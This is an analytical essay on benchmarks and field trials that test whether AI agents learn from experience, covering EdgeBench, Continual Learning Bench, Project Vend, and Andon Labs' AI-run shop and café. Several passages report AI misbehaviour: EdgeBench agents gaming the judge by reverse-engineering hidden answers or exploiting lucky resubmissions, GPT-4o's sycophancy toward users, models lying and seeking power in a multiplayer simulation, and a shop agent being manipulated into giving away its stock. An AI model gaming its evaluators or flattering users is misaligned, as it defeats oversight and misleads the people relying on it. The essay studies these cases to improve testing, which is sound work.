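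$$\hat{g} = f\,\frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{mem}}_{\text{first}} - \bar{r}^{\,0}_{\text{first}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,0}} + (1-f)\,\frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{mem}}_{\text{later}} - \bar{r}^{\,0}_{\text{later}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,0}}$$

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained old lessons best but adapted less well to new conditions. Plain context and Claude Code absorbed new lessons best. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context retained almost nothing, so most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

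The split understates retention because it compares total gains from groups of very different sizes. In the database series, only questions 1 and 21 come first in their variant, and on question 1 the system has nothing yet to remember. That leaves question 21, and one question in 40 can't add much to the total, however well the system remembers. Comparing the average gain per problem in each group would be fairer.

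Two runs illustrate these failures. In the sales series, one agent decided from a single score that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When the next score was slightly lower, it forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. It had reversed its view of a long-term trend twice on very little evidence, whereas a rational forecaster would change its mind in proportion to the evidence. In the survival series, an agent had seen data on family history and cognitive tests in earlier studies. When a later study lacked those variables, it dismissed as irrelevant the 28 patient groups they defined and gave them all the same survival rates.

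### Agents that write reusable skills

Some agents record lessons as skills, which are documents with instructions for a type of task. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work, and arranges 100 in each field from easy to hard. After each task, the agent sees its evaluation and can create or revise skills for later use.

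Three models did better with experience than without it in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and the average score rose by 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these agents also kept their earlier conversations, so the skills they wrote may not have caused the improvement. Guan and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.3-Codex in three of the fields with the same context and feedback but without the ability to write skills.

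| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.466 |
| Context and feedback | 0.605 |
| Context, feedback and written skills | 0.602 |

The gain is 26% of the possible improvement, and essentially all of it comes from context and feedback. Written skills helped with tasks that needed an exact answer or a working file. In healthcare, for example, they raised the score on tasks checked by a program from 0.25 to 0.50. But written skills lowered scores for open-ended answers, perhaps because the agents had tailored them too closely to the criteria used on earlier tasks.

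The quality of the skills also depended on the model. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five fields but rarely reused them, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. GPT-4o seems to have written a new document for each task instead of combining related lessons.

The study is open to Asawa and colleagues' objection to reusing old benchmarks. Guan and colleagues tried to address this by choosing tasks that need overlapping skills, and they report that about 70% of eligible tasks use at least one core skill from an earlier task. But the agents may have learned mostly how answers are graded. In finance, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose by 0.416 on questions with numerical answers and by only 0.038 on questions graded with a rubric. Learning to give a number in the expected format could produce that pattern. All the models saw the tasks in the same order, so the effect of the order is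 unknown.

### EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, measures improvement within a single long task. Its 134 tasks cover areas such as science, software, mathematical proof and games, and took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents had at least 12 hours for each task. An agent can test its work in its own files and submit versions to a separate program, the judge, which scores them by hidden criteria and returns feedback.

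The score at any moment is the best one so far. On average over all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 out of 100 after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12. Scores for single tasks rose in irregular jumps, but the average for each of five models closely followed the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the score after time $t$, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half that ceiling, and $\beta$ is the steepness. If the ceiling is 60, the halfway time is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. Eventually, each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

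Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier. A working program, for example, makes it possible to find the next bug. If $x$ is the share of the ceiling reached so far, progress then follows

$$\frac{dx}{d \log t} = \beta\, x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little is left to improve. The logarithm comes from assuming that each further step in difficulty multiplies the search required.

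The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores, and Zhu and colleagues call it a scaling law. The close fit is weak evidence for this particular curve, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps, so many rising curves that level off would fit well. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they prefer their curve because of the explanation it offers, since the data can't rule out the closest alternative.

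They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the remaining scores, with a typical error of less than one point. But the models' scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so even a forecast of no change would have been fairly close.

### Learning or repeated tries

A best-so-far score also rises when an agent learns nothing, because each attempt is another chance to get a lucky score. While developing the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent exploit this in the game NetHack. It made its play more variable and submitted 311 times, with a best score of 1,501 and an average of 484.

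To check for luck, one experiment gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result was kept. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best results from the restarts averaged 36.1.

The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the improvement isn't all luck, at least for this model on these tasks. But the restarts erased the agent's unfinished work as well as what it had learned. An agent that keeps going will get further than one that has to write the same program six times, even if it learns nothing from the feedback. A fairer control would let each restart keep the files but not the record of what the agent had tried and how it had scored.

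In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues regularly restarted agents on 14 tasks with an empty context window but kept their files and a page of progress notes. GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in one continuous session, while GPT-5.4 scored 27.6 and 26.1. The differences were small, which suggests that the files and notes preserved most of what the agents needed, though the differences varied from task to task.

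A larger context window helped, but its advantage did not grow as experience accumulated. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12 hours.

### The claim that learning speed doubles every three months

Zhu and colleagues define learning speed as the number of points an agent gains in two hours. To try to keep differences in prior knowledge out of the comparison, they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 out of 100. They found that learning speed for the two best models at each release date doubled about every three months. Between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 alone, it rose about eightfold in 221 days, or one doubling about every two and a half months.

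Newer models clearly improve their work much faster on these tasks, both because they submit more often and because a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best. This isn't enough evidence to call the difference "learning speed", because two models can make equally poor first attempts even though one knows far more about how to fix them. That model would then gain more in two hours even if it learned no more from the feedback. The restart experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether the benefit of experience is growing. The trend also can't continue for long, because the scale stops at 100.

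### Learning about the judge

EdgeBench's feedback comes from a program that people designed for each task. Shopkeepers rarely get feedback like this, because customers who resent a price usually stay away without complaining, and customers also stay away for other reasons. An agent that improves with frequent, precise scores may not improve with the feedback a shop provides.

An agent can also learn about the judge instead of the task. In an early version of a task to predict the flow of fluid around a cylinder, an agent used the judge's error reports from more than 400 submissions to calculate the hidden answers. It then submitted them as a table and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best attempt that used physics scored 0.165. In a walking simulation, the judge always used the same random course, and an agent scored 301.5 on that course but averaged about 12 on a hundred others.

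These agents learned from the results of their actions, but the lessons would be useless elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the affected tasks, made the feedback less detailed where it gave answers away, and limited how often agents could submit. A tester can check for this problem by scoring the final work with a measure the agent has never received feedback on.

### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

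Asawa and colleagues conclude that learning from experience remains an open problem and that memory often makes systems worse, whereas Zhu and colleagues report steady improvement along a predictable curve. Their conclusions differ mostly because they measure different things.

Continual Learning Bench tests whether experience with some problems helps with later ones, while EdgeBench tests whether an agent can keep improving one piece of work. An agent might spend twelve hours making an excellent price list for a shop and still be no better at making the next one. EdgeBench wouldn't show this because nothing carries over between tasks, so the improvement it measures need not be a lasting change in what the agent does.

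Mistakes also affect scores differently on the two benchmarks. On Continual Learning Bench, a wrong lesson lowers the score on every problem where the system applies it. On EdgeBench, an agent that follows a wrong lesson for three hours loses only that time, because it keeps its earlier best score.

On both EdgeBench and Continual Learning Bench, keeping experience usually worked better than discarding it, and most of the possible improvement remains. EdgeBench's continuous runs beat the restarts by 6.9 points out of a possible 63.9, a normalised gain of 11%. The best system on Continual Learning Bench had a gain of 25.4%, but the baselines are too different for the order to mean much. To link the two benchmarks, a tester could give an agent several 12-hour tasks of the same type and see whether it performs better at the start of the fifth than a copy that has done none of the others.

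### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out what to do by acting. Asawa and colleagues describe it as a measure of how systems acquire skills within an environment. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

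In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for one model on the same day in September.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The 37-point difference suggests that how a system stores and organises its experience can matter as much as the model. It also means that a model's score is incomplete without the name of the harness.

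Neither score measures how much experience improved performance, because the foundation did not subtract the score of a stateless baseline. A system could do well by learning quickly or by having trained on similar games. Erasing its record of each game partway through and letting it continue would show how much it was relying on what it had learned during that game.

### Learning by changing the weights

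None of the systems in these three benchmark studies changed its weights during the test. Asawa and colleagues would like to add systems that do, and Zhu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning takes too many resources to repeat across so many environments.

According to Asawa and colleagues, other tests of weight updates mostly measure how well a model predicts text, whether it can recall facts trained into it, or how accurate it is on a new task that comes with its own training examples. Such tests show that training can add knowledge or skill, but they don't show whether a system can pick up a hidden regularity from its own successes and failures as it works.

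Training on new tasks can damage a model's older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues give this as a reason recent research has turned to learning in context. The problem isn't settled for large models. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on a seminar where 23 researchers discussed the difficulties of continual training.

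The gain formula works for weight updates too. After each week, the tester would train one copy of the shop's agent on that week's results and leave another unchanged, then give both the same mornings with empty context windows and no notes. Comparing the trained copy with a third copy, which has unchanged weights and the full history in its context, would show whether the training was worth doing. The tester should also check the trained copy on unrelated tasks, such as reading invoices, because its average score on umbrella pricing would not show whether training had made it worse at them.

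## Running trials with real consequences

A tester can replay a simulated shop's mornings as often as necessary, with or without the agent's memory. In a real shop, each morning happens once, and the customers, suppliers and staff make their own decisions. A trial with real money can reveal problems that no simulation contained, but it is much harder to tell from the results how good the agent is.

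### What real stakes add and cost

In a real shop, results arrive late, other factors influence them, and some are misleading. An agent that sells umbrellas at a loss will see sales rise and get grateful messages. Customers also adapt to the agent. Once they learn that it gives a discount to anyone who complains, more will complain, so a policy that worked in the first week may fail in the fourth.

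This realism leaves the tester with less control. A small shop makes few important decisions in a month. People also have to help, because a language model can't carry boxes, and they tend to fix its mistakes. If an employee quietly corrects a bad order, part of that month's profit is due to the employee.

### Designing the trial

For a six-month trial of the agent in the umbrella shop, the tester could do the following.

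1. Fix the outcome measure in advance, including which costs count. It might be profit after stock, wages, rent and the agent's own computing costs, along with the number of regulars who still come.
2. Log every human intervention, who started it, and what the agent would otherwise have done. If the owner corrects a price, the tester should keep the agent's original price too.
3. Keep a comparison arm, such as randomly chosen weeks in which an experienced shopkeeper sets the prices. This gives some idea of the results of the options the agent did not choose.
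4. Record the agent's reason and forecast for each decision before the result is known.
5. Set limits on harm, such as a spending cap and human approval for dismissals. The tester should log each time a limit stops the agent, since the agent's own choice would have turned out differently.
6. Test whether past mistakes recur. Weeks after a correction, the tester can arrange a similar situation with a different product and no reminder. An agent that apologised for its mistake may still repeat it.

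### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose the tester can judge after each decision whether the agent was right. An agent that guesses will be right 50% of the time, and this one is really right 55% of the time. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the agent is only guessing. The number of independent decisions needed is

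$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is 0.50 and $p_1$ is 0.55. The first term in the numerator allows for a guessing agent's good luck, and the second for a skilled agent's bad luck. The result is about 780 decisions, or more than two years at one a day. Larger differences need far fewer.

| True success rate | Decisions needed to tell it from 50% |
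|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

If the tester compares the agent with a shopkeeper whose success rate is also unknown, telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,565 decisions from each. In a trial of 60 decisions, an agent with a 55% success rate has roughly a 10% chance of producing a significant result. An agent that tosses a coin will be right at least 55% of the time in about a quarter of such trials.

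These figures assume independent decisions. If the agent sets ten prices every morning and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 2,190 prices over 219 mornings.

A count of trades can mislead in the same way. A trading agent that makes 500 trades in a month, most of them bets that the same few shares will rise, has in effect made only a few bets. The number of years of returns needed to detect an agent's lead over the market is about $(2.8/S)^2$, where $S$ is the average yearly lead divided by how much that lead typically varies from year to year. An agent that beats the market by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a typical variation of 10 points, has an $S$ of 1 and needs almost eight years.

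Detecting large mistakes takes fewer observations. If an agent unknowingly sells something for less than it paid, one sale is enough to show the problem. Short trials are therefore much better at finding serious weaknesses than at demonstrating a small advantage.

### Project Vend

The best-documented trial took place in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial's first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the full history would not have fitted in its context window. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius,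 also acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Claudius raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95.

A tester should check whether a system repeats its mistakes, because its reply to a correction can wrongly suggest that it has learned. For example, Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

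The second phase went better. Anthropic's report on it, *Project Vend* (2025), says weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed many things at once. It used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse the web, and collect payment before ordering. A second agent made branded merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.

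Anthropic thinks forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request was among the most effective changes. It is less impressed with the addition of a chief executive, which had mixed effects.

| Type of concession | Change after the chief executive arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

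A refund or credit gives up the whole price, while a discount usually gives up only part of it. A tester who had counted only discounts would have missed the refunds and credits and recorded a clear success. Seymour also approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says the two shared many blind spots.

The trial had no comparison arm, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Some of the improvement may have come because the customers, who were Anthropic staff, had begun to tire of asking for deals. Most of the demonstrable learning was done by people at Anthropic, who saw what went wrong and changed the tools, instructions and models. The trial did not test whether Claudius would have improved from its own experience with everything else unchanged.

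The new version could still be fooled. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

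### From simulation to real shops

Andon Labs had earlier built Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. Testers can repeat the simulation as often as they like, while the company's real machines produced little data by comparison. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines and six language models, with just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine.

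In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders cared more about finding out what Luna could and couldn't handle than about making money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the shop would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

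The founders were right about the loss, but reports differ on its size. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* puts it at $40,000 after about four months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that Luna was "down $62,000" at around the same time. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 of the budget was left, with revenue of about $20,000. Andon Labs had separately paid about $20,000 to use Claude.

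The higher figure could include the cost of Claude, which would bring the $40,000 loss to about $60,000, or someone may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. Rent would come to $37,500 over five months, so whether it is charged to Luna affects the result more than almost any price Luna set. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Revenue of $20,000 over five months is about $130 a day.

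Luna's most-discussed decision was to dismiss an employee. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out.

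It is hard to say how much of this decision was Luna's. It wrote the policy and made the recommendation, but it might never have acted without the prompt. One of the founders thought a human boss would have acted much sooner, which is plausible, but no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), but on Claude Fable 5 by July. If Luna had become a stricter manager over the summer, the new model could have been the reason.

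The trial limited the harm to staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay. These protections may also make Luna's leniency look less risky than it would be if the shop had to cover the wages.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of over $4,000 in the first 14 days. It also reports that one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and that a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the total includes these two unusual deals, they account for almost a third of it, and ordinary trade was weaker than the headline suggests.

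Mona also spent heavily. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that it spent about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000 while running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

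Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5 to compare the two models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). A barista noticed that Mona began to check stock closely and ask why customers hadn't bought more. This change in manner is believable, but a comparison of profits would be weak because Gemini ran the shop in its opening weeks, with set-up costs and curious visitors, and GPT-5.5 ran it in the summer. Alternating the models every fortnight would have been fairer, although each would still have started with the stock the other left.

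In November, the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in. It is also hard to learn from so few sales. If a new menu raised purchases from 10 to 11 a day, and only chance otherwise affected the daily numbers, a tester would need to try each menu for about 165 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

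### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Mona did respond to results. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that when Mona saw unsold pastries going to waste in the summer, it stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food, leaving only a wrapped chocolate ball. Waste fell, but a barista described groups of office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving.

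Mona's records would show every pastry the café threw away, but not the customers who left without buying one. An agent that learns only from recorded costs and sales can therefore cut a product, see costs fall, and conclude that the cut was right. The tester could have caught the mistake by having staff count the people who left without buying anything, or by restoring the pastries on randomly chosen days.

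OpenAI, a much larger company, made a similar mistake with far better data. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

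OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automatic evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

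The GPT-4o trial had a comparison group, unlike the shops. Adding more users would not have revealed the sycophancy, because the test measured whether people liked the replies, and they did. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The explanation is still partly a guess. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the flattery. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the user ratings would show how much the ratings contributed.

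Users' reactions to earlier replies changed the model's weights, so the model learned from outcomes in the sense used in testing. It learned to win approval, but it could not have learned from the ratings that this was sometimes bad for the user. Restoring the old version undid what the model had learned. OpenAI also learned that its tests had a gap, so it added an evaluation for flattery, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

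### Where field trials and controlled tests disagree

Field trials can test an agent's judgment in situations where nobody has told it that there is a decision to make. Claudius, for example, had to notice for itself that it needed to decide whether to accept $100 for a $15 pack of drinks, and whether to believe a customer's claim about a vote. These trials also include people who keep pushing after the agent has said no. An agent that prices well from a fixed set of records may still give away its profit when it talks with customers.

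A loss doesn't by itself show poor judgment, because a good manager can also fail in a poor location. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in a multiplayer version of the Vending-Bench simulation. The café later ran on GPT-5.5 and still made no profit. The simulation may have left out what matters in a café, or the café may have been unprofitable under any manager. A comparison with a human manager who had the same budget and a similar site would help to distinguish these explanations.

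The simulations also leave it unclear whether ruthlessness improves a model's results. Distill Intelligence reports that the Opus models lied and sought power in the multiplayer test but did no better as a result, while etailment reports that one of Andon Labs' founders pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Neither result shows what would happen in a real shop, where mistreated employees can leave and cheated customers can tell their neighbours.

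Controlled tests of learning look more encouraging than trials with real consequences. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over its stateless baseline, while Claudius went back to discounts within days and Luna lost track of its own policy. The benchmark's series are short, whereas an agent running a shop may have to remember a rule months later, when nothing in front of it mentions the rule. Luna's policy was still in its memory, but Luna didn't retrieve it at the right time, a failure that a benchmark can't detect if it keeps the whole history in view.

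Testers can combine the strengths of both methods by turning field incidents into controlled tests. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs replayed the dismissal decision on seven models. Testers could repeat such a case many times, with the policy in view in some runs and buried among four months of messages in others. This would show whether a model is lenient because it fails to recall the rule or because it decides not to enforce it.
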